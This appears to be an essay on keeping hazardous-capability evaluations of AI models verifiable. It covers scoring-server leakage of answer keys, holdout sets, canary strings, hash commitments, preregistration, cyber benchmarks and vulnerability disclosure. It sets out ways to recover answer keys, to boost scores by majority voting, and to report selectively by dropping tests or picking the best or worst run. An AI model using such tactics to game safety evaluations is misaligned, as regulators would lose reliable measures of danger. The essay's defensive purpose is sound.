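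A more detailed reply makes the answer key much easier to recover. With separate scores for three topics of 100 questions each, the minimum falls from 73 submissions to 31. If the server marks every question separately, three submissions are enough: all A, all B and all C. Any question still unsolved must be D. SecureBio's multiple-response format offers more protection because each question has far more than four possible answers. A key to 300 such questions could hold 1,200 to 3,000 bits and would need at least 146 submissions.

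An open scoring server would be a poor choice for a hazardous test, even if it returned only totals. The answer key contains expert solutions, and someone who already has the questions could use the server to find out which of a model's suggestions work. This is a greater danger than a developer learning the key to make its model look safe, since the developer could do that by submitting bad answers.

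People can also raise a score without recovering the answer key. Suppose someone who hasn't read the questions submits 100 sets of random guesses to a test with 300 yes-or-no questions. They reverse all the answers in any set that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote on each question. The combined answers should be about 68% correct.

Repeated scoring can mislead even if nobody tries to cheat. Trask and colleagues cite a study reporting that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. On a hazardous-capability test, a developer might prefer to publish the lowest score. If 27 equally capable versions each took a 300-question test once and scored around 50%, the lowest score could by chance be nearly six points below the average.

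### Rounding and rationing scores

The institute can reduce the leak by rounding scores to the nearest ten percentage points. The server then has only 11 possible replies, and recovering the four-choice key takes at least 174 submissions. Replying only "above threshold" or "below threshold" raises the minimum to 600. Like score bands, though, these coarser replies hide gradual progress. With rounding, a model that improves from 56% to 64% gets 60% both times.

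Rationing keeps the scores exact but limits how many the developer can get. Five scores on 300 questions carry at most 41 bits, equivalent to about 20 answers. But five attempts may be too few for good elicitation, because a developer would use them up on a handful of prompts and settings. The server can at least allow repeated runs of the same setup and return only their average. The average of ten runs carries at most 11.6 bits, compared with 82 for ten separate scores.

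### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a more selective method for machine-learning competitions. The server publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

Suppose the baking institute sets the step at five percentage points. The developer's first model answers 72 of 120 questions correctly, and the server publishes 60%. The next version answers 76 correctly, or 63.3%, but the server still publishes 60%. A third version answers 79 correctly, or 65.8%. That beats 60% by more than five points, so the server rounds it to the nearest step and publishes 65%. Someone who submits random guesses mostly sees the same number again and learns very little.

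The drawback is that the server doesn't report improvements smaller than the step, and the step has to be fairly large on a short test. Blum and Hardt's guaranteed limit on the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about eight times as many questions. In another version, the server adjusts the step to how much two submissions differ from question to question.

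The Ladder is an awkward fit for hazardous-capability tests because it reports the best score so far, while a regulator needs to know how the latest model did. If the developer removes dangerous knowledge and the model's true score falls from 65% to 30%, the server will keep reporting 65%. The institute could start a new ladder for each model, but then testing each model would leak more information about the hidden test set.

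In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues use two sets of questions, one visible to developers and one hidden. The server compares a model's scores on the two. If they are close, it returns the score on the visible set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. Once the allowance runs out, the institute has to replace the hidden set. The server also adds a little noise to the cut-off for "close", so that developers can't work out its exact value.

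For example, the institute might share 60 questions and keep another 60 hidden. If a model gets 70% on the visible set and 68% on the hidden one, the server returns 70%. A model trained on the visible questions might get 90% on the visible set and 67% on the hidden one. The server might return 64%, because it adds noise to the hidden score. The developer learns that the model hasn't improved as much as it seemed, but not its exact hidden score.

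This method requires the institute to show developers questions similar to the hidden ones. For a hazardous test, it can show them only to approved borrowers, since harmless substitutes might produce different scores just because they cover different subjects. The noise would also prevent readers from checking whether a score is arithmetically possible.

### Holdout sets and canary strings

SecureBio uses a simpler version of the two-set idea to detect cheating and leaks. Under its July 2026 rules, it keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with no outside organization, and it regularly compares models' scores on the holdout with their scores on the other tasks. A model that does much better on the other tasks may have trained on them.

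A small holdout can only detect large differences. If a model gets 65% on 120 shared cake questions and 45% on 40 holdout questions, the standard error of the difference is about nine points. The 20-point gap is just large enough to be statistically significant, but a 15-point gap would not be. The gap could also arise because the holdout questions are harder, which the institute can check by testing older models that finished training before anyone outside had seen the shared questions. If those models also score 20 points lower on the holdout, the gap is not evidence of cheating.

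Running a holdout set on a hosted model risks exposing the questions, because they pass through the developer's servers. The institute could run the set only on models it can download, or use up a few questions each time it tests a hosted model. An enclave would be better. MLCommons' reserve prompts suited the Gemini pilot because no developer had received them in an earlier test.

SecureBio also adds canary strings to its evaluations. A canary string is a piece of text, such as a long random code, that appears nowhere else. If it turns up on a public website, someone has probably copied the evaluation file. A developer can search for the string in its training data and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably trained on the file.

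The absence of a canary string proves much less, because people can copy a question without the marker. A search for the canary would also miss a translated or reworded cake question, which would teach a model the same answer. Rajore and colleagues note that a model may do better on a translated benchmark if it has seen the English original.

SecureBio's rules also forbid firms from training on any part of its evaluations. SecureBio says its procedures would withstand harmful misuse even if a firm broke its contract, but it does not explain how in the rules. SecureBio plans to state in future reports which of its evaluations are private, shared or public. Readers would then know which scores are most exposed to leakage.

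### Who can't run the test

Some of the people best placed to criticize a hidden test may not be able to get access to it. The groups that the Frontier Model Forum lists for the virology test do not include journalists, independent critics or university virologists who don't work on AI safety, though a virologist might be the most likely person to spot a wrong answer in the answer key.

To repeat an evaluation, an approved borrower also needs access to the model that was tested. Someone who borrowed the original virology test today could not repeat SecureBio's April test of GPT-5.5, because SecureBio had those pre-release versions for only eight days, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The public product might score lower because of the filters, or differently because the model had changed. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give evaluators stable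 access to the same model even after newer versions replace it.

Developers can refuse even government institutes access to their models. Anthropic declined to let the UK's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). An outsider who wants to rerun a hidden test on a closed model therefore needs permission from both the test's owner and the model's owner. The people who can get both are often developers, their contractors, or evaluators who depend on developers for future access.

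A test owner can let other critics request limited reruns without lending them anything. The baking institute could invite anyone to name a public model and propose settings, then run the hidden questions on its own machines and return the total score. A critic who suspected poor elicitation could test whether a better prompt raised the score. The institute would have to ration these requests and refuse to publish results that would point attackers to a weakly guarded model.

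Rerunning a model on a hidden test set still doesn't check whether the test is valid. Rajore and colleagues suggest having an auditor check the quality of a private benchmark, and MLCommons already keeps its full jailbreak records for authorized reviewers. The auditor could be a university virologist whom the borrowing rules exclude.

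## Committing to hidden materials before results are known

Even if an auditor approves a hidden test, outsiders can't tell whether the model took that test. Rajore and colleagues point out that a benchmark's owner could show the auditor good questions and then run poor ones on the model. The owner could also drop awkward questions or change a threshold after seeing the score. Evaluators can make such changes detectable by publishing a short digital fingerprint of the hidden material before the test.

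The fingerprint, or hash, comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to rebuild a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

### Commit, test, report, reveal

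The cake developer could use a hash as follows.

1. *Commit.* The developer puts its 120 questions, answer key, grading rules and threshold of 30 rescue answers into one file. It adds a long random number, which it keeps secret, and publishes the hash of the whole file.
2. *Test.* The developer runs the model on the questions and grades the answers.
3. *Report.* The developer publishes the score and the threshold, and repeats the original hash.
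4. *Reveal.* The developer gives the file and the random number to a baking institute that has agreed to keep them confidential. The institute computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

If the developer raised the threshold after seeing the score, the original file would still contain the old threshold, and an edited file would have a different hash. The institute would notice either way. Other readers have to rely on the institute's statement, but the comparison is mechanical and takes seconds.

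Cryptographers call this a commitment scheme. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives its two requirements. The published string must reveal nothing about the file (hiding), and the owner must be unable to produce a different file later that matches the string (binding). To cheat, the developer would have to prepare two files with the same hash, one with each threshold. With SHA-256, that would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

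The date a hash is published matters as much as the hash itself. SecureBio got access to GPT-5.5 on 2 April 2026, so publishing a hash on 1 April would have shown that it had chosen its questions before it could try them on the model. A developer testing its own model can run the questions privately, publish the hash afterwards and then announce the test as if it had not yet run it. It can rule this out only by publishing the hash before the model exists.

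An honest evaluator may still need to correct a wrong answer key after the test. It can publish the scores under both the original and corrected keys, and show both keys to the institute.

### Why the hash needs a random secret

Without the random number, people could guess short or predictable material. A file containing only "Threshold: 30 out of 40" would have 41 likely versions, and anyone could hash all 41 to see which one matched.

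Someone can recover an answer key or a blanked-out word from a hash by guessing. Suppose a developer publishes a hash of each question and later prints one question with the word "glass" blanked out. A reader can try "glass", "steel" and "ceramic" in the blank and see which one produces the published hash. Hashing each question together with a secret of 32 random bytes prevents this, because the reader would also have to guess the secret, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

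Some proposals can't use such a secret. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) suggests testing models on subjects such as bioterrorism with public questions and hashed answers. A developer would hash its model's answer and check whether it matched, without seeing the answer key. The organizer wouldn't need the answer key either, since experts could submit hashed answers and the organizer could keep the questions on which their hashes agreed. But outsiders can check an answer only if they have everything else that went into the hash, so only the answer can be secret.

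Attackers can therefore guess the answers, and they need at most two attempts for a yes-or-no question. Bricman recommends obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. At that rate, a list of 1,000 possible answers takes about 17 hours, or ten minutes on 100 cores. An attacker could also use a language model to put the most likely answers first. The answers must match exactly, so "metal tin" and "metal pan" would count as different. The public questions could still create an attention hazard.

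### Revealing one item with a hash tree

With a single hash of the whole file, the institute has to see every question to check any of them. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one question for checking and keep the others hidden.

For a test with eight questions, the developer hashes each question together with its answer and its own random secret. It then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Repeating this gives two hashes and finally one, called the root, which the developer publishes. To reveal question 3, the developer gives the institute the question, answer and secret, along with three other hashes from the tree. The institute uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one.

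| Step | What the institute hashes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Question 3, its answer and its secret | Hash 3 |
| 2 | Hash 3 and hash 4 (supplied) | Hash 3–4 |
| 3 | Hash 1–2 (supplied) and hash 3–4 | Hash 1–4 |
| 4 | Hash 1–4 and hash 5–8 (supplied) | Root |

If the result matches the published root, question 3 was in the original test. The supplied hashes reveal nothing about the other seven questions. For a 120-question test, the developer needs to supply at most seven hashes.

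Each question needs a separate secret, because revealing a shared one would let the institute check guesses at the other answers. The developer also has to publish the number of questions alongside the root. Otherwise it could commit to 128 questions and report only the 120 that gave the most convenient score.

### Opening items at random

The institute can use the tree to check a sample. If a share *f* of the questions are flawed and the institute opens *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

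1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a tenth of the questions are flawed, a random sample of 20 will include at least one flawed question 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). This formula assumes a very large test, but for the cake test, with 12 flawed questions out of 120, the chance is slightly higher, at 90%.

Random opening is good at finding widespread problems but often misses rare ones. If the developer had tampered with only five of the 120 questions, opening 20 would reveal at least one of them about 60% of the time. Even with 15 flawed questions, the institute would find none about 5% of the time, so a clean sample doesn't rule out quite a few flaws.

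These figures also assume that the reviewer recognizes every flaw. If the reviewer misses half of them, the chance of detecting a 10% flaw rate with 20 questions falls from 88% to 64%. The reviewer therefore has to know the subject and be someone the evaluator can trust with hazardous material. This could be a government AI institute with its own specialists, or a vetted university scientist who has no stake in the model. The reviewer could then publish the number of questions opened and the number and type of flaws, without revealing the questions. Publishing 20 questions would use up a sixth of the cake test and might release dangerous answers.

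The developer must not choose the sample, and the reviewer shouldn't be able to pick the most sensitive questions. Hong and colleagues solved a similar problem in their laboratory trial by assigning people to groups with the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers. They registered in advance the times from which they would take numbers. The cake developer could publish its root on Monday and use the beacon's number from noon on Friday to select the 20 questions. It couldn't swap a dangerous question for a safer one without invalidating the sample.

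### Registering thresholds

Most thresholds aren't hazardous to publish, so evaluators can register them in plain text on a site they can't edit. A developer's own web page is a poor substitute because the developer can change it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, tracks thresholds among other commitments.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing the test rather than debating them during it. But if only the threshold is fixed, the developer can still choose which result to compare with it. For example, the cake model might average 28 rescue answers but get 31 in its best run. The registration should therefore also specify how to combine runs, which answers to exclude and how to treat refusals.

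In a hazardous-capability study, Hong and colleagues registered the trial publicly before it began, and registered a detailed analysis plan before they knew which results came from participants with access to AI. For one task, they later cut the amount that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because the supplies they had given participants were too limited. They also replaced a statistical test that was unsuitable for so few successes. They made both changes before they knew the groups' results. Readers can compare the changes with the original registration and decide whether they were reasonable.

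This trial used harmless materials, so its registration revealed little sensitive information. For more sensitive studies, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that government AI institutes run a secure register. The institutes would review the methods before data collection and show the plans only to approved auditors. Unlike a hash, this would let reviewers object to a bad threshold while there was still time to change it.

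### Bad tests and dropped tests

A matching hash doesn't show that a test is valid, because a developer can commit to poor questions and later reveal them unchanged. It also doesn't show that the model answered those questions. To show that, the evaluator needs a witness, a cryptographic proof, or protected hardware that checks the questions against the hash before running them.

Dropped tests are harder to deal with. Suppose a model's ability is exactly at the danger threshold, so each of five equally good tests has an even chance of giving a reassuring result. There is a 97% chance that at least one will. A developer could commit to all five and report only a reassuring one, and its hash would still match.

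A shared register that listed every commitment and never deleted any would help, because readers could then ask about the four hashes that the developer never opened. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem with a form that requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they used during development. Neither method detects unregistered tests that a developer keeps secret. An outside evaluator that uses a hosted model is somewhat easier to check, because the developer's logs may show unregistered tests.

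Researchers can rule out earlier runs on a model by registering the test before the model exists. In ordinary research, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its data, 11 configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a rule for choosing future models on 25 March 2026, then tested six models released after that date. Evaluators could do the same with a hazardous test by publishing only its hash. However, a test fixed months ahead may lack the best elicitation methods for the new model.

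### Where evaluators have used hashes

No published hazardous-capability evaluation appears to have committed to its questions, answer key and thresholds in this way before testing. The nearest example concerns a model's outputs. In the post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of 15 withheld documents on software flaws that Anthropic's model had found or learned to exploit. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. On 17 July 2026 the post still listed only the hashes, but the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August.

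These hashes can eventually show that Anthropic had the documents in April, but not that it chose its tests fairly, because it published the hashes after the testing. Until the documents come out, the hashes also reveal nothing about their quality, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". The hashes therefore couldn't resolve the doubts of critics such as Tom's Hardware, which questioned how many of the flaws were realistic or exploitable.

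Anthropic (2026) has since extended the method to a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, and withdrawn and duplicate findings stay visible. A register of evaluations would need the same rule. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. The listed contents of each hashed file also don't include a random secret. That matters little for a long technical report, which nobody could guess word for word, but it would be a serious omission for a short answer key.

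*MedPhysBench* (2026), a harmless benchmark on medical physics, comes closer to committing to the test itself. It publishes a hash that fixes the values used in its 1,200 hidden questions, and separate hashes that fix the wording and the grading software. A secret 32-byte key generates the questions, so if they leak, the benchmark's owners can choose a new key and make a new set. Writers of hazardous questions could adopt the hashing more easily than the generator, since expert questions about laboratory work are hard to produce from a formula.

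### When a delay makes release safer

An evaluator can also promise to publish the hidden material on a fixed date, and anyone can then check it against the earlier hash. Delay lowers the hazard only if something makes the material less useful to an attacker in the meantime.

Software flaws can become safer to disclose over time because developers can repair them, but an evaluator that publishes on a fixed date may expose a flaw that nobody has fixed. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 2 November, it knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That share will probably rise, because some reports were only days old and others may have been false alarms. Even after developers release a patch, users need time to install it.

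A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards also becomes safer to publish once the developer has updated the model. But as Maple and colleagues note, nobody can centrally patch a model with public weights.

An answer key about a biological weapon doesn't become safe with time unless a countermeasure appears. Questions published without answers may become more hazardous, because a freely available model might be able to answer next year what no model can answer now. Evaluators should keep such material restricted and review it periodically, without promising a release date.

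Delayed release works best for material that evaluators withhold for reasons other than hazard. Once they retire a test, they no longer need to keep it out of models' training data, so they can publish any harmless questions. They can release most grading rules as soon as testing ends.

Someone has to keep the original file and the random secret hashed with it. Nobody can recover them from the hash, so if the evaluator loses them or decides not to release them, outsiders may be unable to check the commitment. Leaving a sealed copy with a government institute at the start would prevent that.

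## What cybersecurity evaluations can publish

Evaluators can often publish a cybersecurity test in full. A typical open test asks a model to solve a puzzle from a hacking competition or to reproduce a software flaw that developers have already repaired. The puzzles protect nothing of value, and anyone can study a repaired flaw by comparing the program before and after the repair, so publishing the test gives attackers little new information. "The WMDP Benchmark" likewise filtered its cybersecurity questions more lightly than its other questions.

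Software can also do the grading. In a "capture the flag" competition, a player who breaks into a program finds a secret string, called the flag, and submits it as proof. The answer key is a list of these strings, so it contains no expert solutions to copy. If the flaw has been repaired, the grader can run the model's input on the versions of the program from before and after the repair and check that only the earlier one crashes.

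Defenders also use material from cybersecurity evaluations. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real flaws, lets security teams see how established defences hold up against AI attackers. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests whether models can find, demonstrate and repair 920 flaws in 139 projects. Its developers published the data, grading software and ready-made test environments so that others can rerun the whole test.

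### Open benchmarks and their scores

*Cybench* (2024) has 40 puzzles from four competitions. It divides puzzles into smaller steps, so that evaluators can compare models too weak to finish. The best models no longer have that problem. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners, scored 100% in April 2026, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles because of technical constraints. If the model had failed the other five, its score would have been 87.5%, which anyone with access to the model could check by running those five.

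*CyberGym* (2025) is larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Scores rose from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for Mythos Preview, according to a *CyberGym* results page. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% in June 2026. That score has a standard error of about one point, so the two Mythos models are indistinguishable on this test.

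Epoch AI, a research group, found that models were scoring close to the maximum on many older cyber benchmarks, so these benchmarks could hide large differences between them. It recommended newer ones such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but these may not stay useful for long either. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, according to Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. These scores date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer models may have scored higher.

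Outsiders may not be able to check a reported score even when the test is open. Box notes that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, scored zero on the same cyber tests because of its safeguards. Rerunning CyberGym on Fable 5 therefore couldn't confirm Mythos 5's score of 83.8%.

### Where full publication stops

Repaired flaws become a weaker test as models improve. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had nearly saturated their existing benchmarks, and that a model may remember the solution to a known flaw, so they had it search real software for flaws that nobody had reported. A model can't have memorized those, and the software's maintainers can repair whatever it finds. But each discovery creates a new hazard, because the evaluator now knows about a flaw that could harm real users.

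Working attack code, called an exploit, is usually more hazardous than the task it solves, so an evaluator can publish the task and the score but withhold the code the model wrote. If the flaw is already public, others can still run the test on their own models and use the grading software to check for success.

Simulated networks are harder to publish because they connect many weaknesses into a route through an organization. The more closely the simulation resembles a real company's network, the more its layout and a transcript of a successful attack would help someone attack similar companies. A simplified network would be safer to release, but success on it would be weaker evidence about real attacks.

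### Tell the maintainer, wait, publish

Security researchers already use coordinated vulnerability disclosure to report dangerous flaws. The finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainers, gives them time to release a patch, and then publishes the details.

Google Project Zero has a well-known *90+30 policy* for disclosing software flaws. Maintainers have 90 days to release a patch. If they meet the deadline, Google's researchers wait 30 days after the patch's release before publishing, so that users can install it. If they miss it, the researchers normally publish anyway, although they may grant a short extension. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

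Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline from 90 days to 30 for the two highest severity levels and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws Anthropic reports on 1 January 2027. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a severe flaw is patched just before the deadline, those details would be published about 60 days after the report, compared with up to 135 under the old rules.

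### What a report can say during the wait

When Carlini and colleagues published their April report, over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. The report therefore described a few patched flaws in detail and some others only in general terms, and it included hashes as commitments to the contents of the withheld documents. Anthropic's later public ledger releases information in stages.

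| Stage | What Anthropic shows the public |
| --- | --- |
| Before it tells the maintainer | Hash and date of commitment |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, type of flaw and identifier, usually with the file needed to check the hash |

Counts are the safest figures to publish, and readers can check them against each other. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. But of the 5,087 reports to maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without the same independent review, so the 94.2% rate doesn't apply to most of the reported flaws. It may not hold for the unreviewed candidates either, because the firms may have received the most promising ones.

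Counts can also change for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November, mainly because the company had found that many reported flaws were duplicates. Anthropic explained the correction, which readers could otherwise have mistaken for lost data.

*Severity ratings* show whether flaws matter, but readers need to know who assigned them. In the April report, human reviewers gave the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Carlini and colleagues used this to suggest that the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But they had sent reviewers the flaws that seemed most severe, so the agreement might not hold for the others. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Anthropic later acknowledged that Claude rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did.

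Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also showed that an outsider can check some of the ledger during the wait. About three weeks after it appeared, he found ten flaws that were past the 90-day deadline but that Anthropic had not revealed. The ledger also lacked a flaw that Anthropic had publicly credited to Mythos Preview, though the November version includes it. Garrity could not check the severity ratings because Anthropic had not published the measurements behind them.

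The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had refused to release details and was effectively asking readers to trust it (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). His complaint is fair for the flaws still under embargo, but readers can inspect the evidence for the ones Anthropic has revealed.

Evaluators have to be especially careful with hints about where a flaw is. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, saw automated probes of a website about ten minutes after maintainers shared a patch for discussion. He also found that AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's warning that open-source projects will have to change how they respond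 to security problems.

Some older forms of partial disclosure are riskier if an AI agent can cheaply search a named product for flaws. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero, the team names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, so that companies that build on the product can prepare. Willis expected this to give attackers no material help because the team withholds all technical details, but such an agent would make that less certain. Anthropic's practice of withholding the affected project's name until the disclosure window closes is safer, but users of the software get no early warning.

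### Whether a patch still makes publication safe

A patch shows attackers the flaw it fixes before every user has installed it. In the past, attackers usually needed weeks to turn that information into an exploit. In the security company Mandiant's 2020 analysis of 25 flaws, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into working exploits. They gave the models 18 patches for part of the Firefox browser and 21 for the core of Windows, and Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight flaws in each set. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours, while the median Firefox patch had been public in the source code for 19 days before users received it. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. A new Windows patch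 typically takes seven days to reach 90% of managed computers, so an attacker could have several days to use an exploit.

The experiment covers only part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues tested a standalone part of Firefox, and an attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection. Mythos Preview also failed to produce an exploit for more than half of the patches. Even so, a delay that used to depend on scarce human expertise now often depends on access to a capable model.

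Evidence from real attacks is more mixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google attributes the increase, about two thirds in the monthly rate, mainly to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in previously unknown ones.

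Published attack code shortens the delay further. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* that the security company CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited, within 48 hours, 91% of flaws that had public demonstration code. If CrowdStrike counted only flaws that attackers eventually used, the share of all flaws with public code would be lower. Meanwhile, Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that a Moody's report put the median time to patch flaws known to be under attack at 87 days.

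Patching lowers the hazard, but mostly when users install the patch rather than when maintainers release it. A 30-day wait before publishing technical details now gives less protection against attackers who can reconstruct them from the patch. It still helps against those who can't, and ready-made code would save even capable attackers some work. Evaluators should base the wait on how many users have updated, where they can measure it, and allow longer for equipment that owners can't easily update, such as medical devices. They can also publish a description of the flaw without ever releasing the working exploit.

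### A network exercise behind closed doors

Evaluators usually publish much less about simulated networks. AISI's private exercise "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from studying a corporate network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

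| Check | CyberGym | "The Last Ones" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalculation | Readers can check a score against the 1,507 tasks | Readers can check the rates, but ten attempts leave a wide margin of error |
| Rerun | Anyone with access to the same model | AISI and partners it admits |
| Validity check | Specialists can inspect the tasks | Readers depend on AISI's description |
| Integrity check | A full rerun can expose dropped tasks, but not unreported runs | Readers need a prior commitment or a witness |

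Readers can still work out from the published figures that much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three attempts it finished. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make about 220 steps in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of them. The seven failures therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

A completion rate from ten attempts is also imprecise. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of roughly 10% to 60%. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. The improvement on the first exercise could be real, but two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in about 26% of such comparisons.

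AISI's description lets readers partly check the evaluation's validity. According to AISI, the model starts with access to the network, the network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. A high completion rate therefore doesn't show that a model could take over a well-defended company. But readers can't tell whether any of the 32 steps is unrealistically easy, or whether the simulation contains clues that a real network wouldn't.

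A second evaluator can provide some of the missing scrutiny. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, and "The Last Ones" was among the tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the leading cyber models. Their agreement is stronger evidence if each ran the exercise separately than if both relied on the same setup and logs.

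AISI could also publish the number of steps completed in each of the ten attempts, along with the time or computing limit. Readers could then see whether the failed attempts stopped at the same point, which might indicate a single hard step or a fault in the simulation. The step numbers would give an attacker almost no help if AISI kept the contents of each step private.

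## What biological, chemical and nuclear evaluations can publish

Maintainers can patch a software flaw, but a published method for making a toxic chemical or a dangerous virus will still work in ten years. Evaluators in these fields therefore can't rely on delayed release.

The law limits what evaluators can publish, but the limits differ by field. In the United States, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone creates it. In chemistry, treaties and export rules name specific substances. In biology, most laws control dangerous organisms rather than information about them, so evaluators mostly decide for themselves what is too hazardous to publish. One US criminal statute covers all weapons of mass destruction. It forbids people to distribute instructions if they intend a violent crime or know that the recipient intends one, so an evaluator who publishes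 in good faith is unlikely to break it.

### How US export rules treat test items

The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods with both civilian and military uses, including certain chemicals, organisms and laboratory equipment. They also cover "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An expert answer on how to produce a listed chemical might meet that definition, though a question about general chemistry does not.

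The exclusions for published information and for the results of fundamental research matter to evaluators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) has separate provisions for each, and the bureau's *EAR Table of Contents 2021* (2020) still lists both. Information counts as published if anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. Fundamental research is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. In an example from official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), someone who wants to send a copy of their doctoral research abroad needs no licence if the work qualifies as fundamental research. Otherwise they need a licence or an exception.

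These exclusions have an odd effect on partial disclosure. Suppose the export rules covered the guild's caramel know-how and the cake developer wanted to share its 120 questions and answer key.

| What the developer does | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Posts the file online for anyone to copy | Published, so outside the rules |
| Emails the file to a baking institute abroad | An export, which may need a licence |
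| Shows the file to a foreign pastry chef in its US office | A "deemed export" to the chef's country, which may need a licence |

The last row can apply even when nothing leaves the United States. *Export controlled materials*, a guide for laboratories at RPI, a US university, warns that handing over controlled technology inside the country can count as an export to the recipient's home country.

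An evaluator might therefore need a licence to send a hidden test to a trusted partner abroad, even though it could lawfully put the same test on its website. The fundamental-research exclusion is unlikely to help, because the evaluator does not intend to publish the questions. The legal burden falls mainly on private sharing, which is usually safer than publication. The exclusion for published information is also not a measure of how hazardous that information is.

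Evaluators shouldn't rely on the exclusion without legal advice. It doesn't cover classified information, and separate rules apply to military items and nuclear technology. Outside lawyers checked WMDP's questions before release.

Other governments have similar controls. Through the Australia Group, 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls on materials and technology for chemical and biological weapons. European rules also exempt public information and basic scientific research, but officials can interpret these exemptions narrowly. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a study on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He got the licence, and a court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed one.

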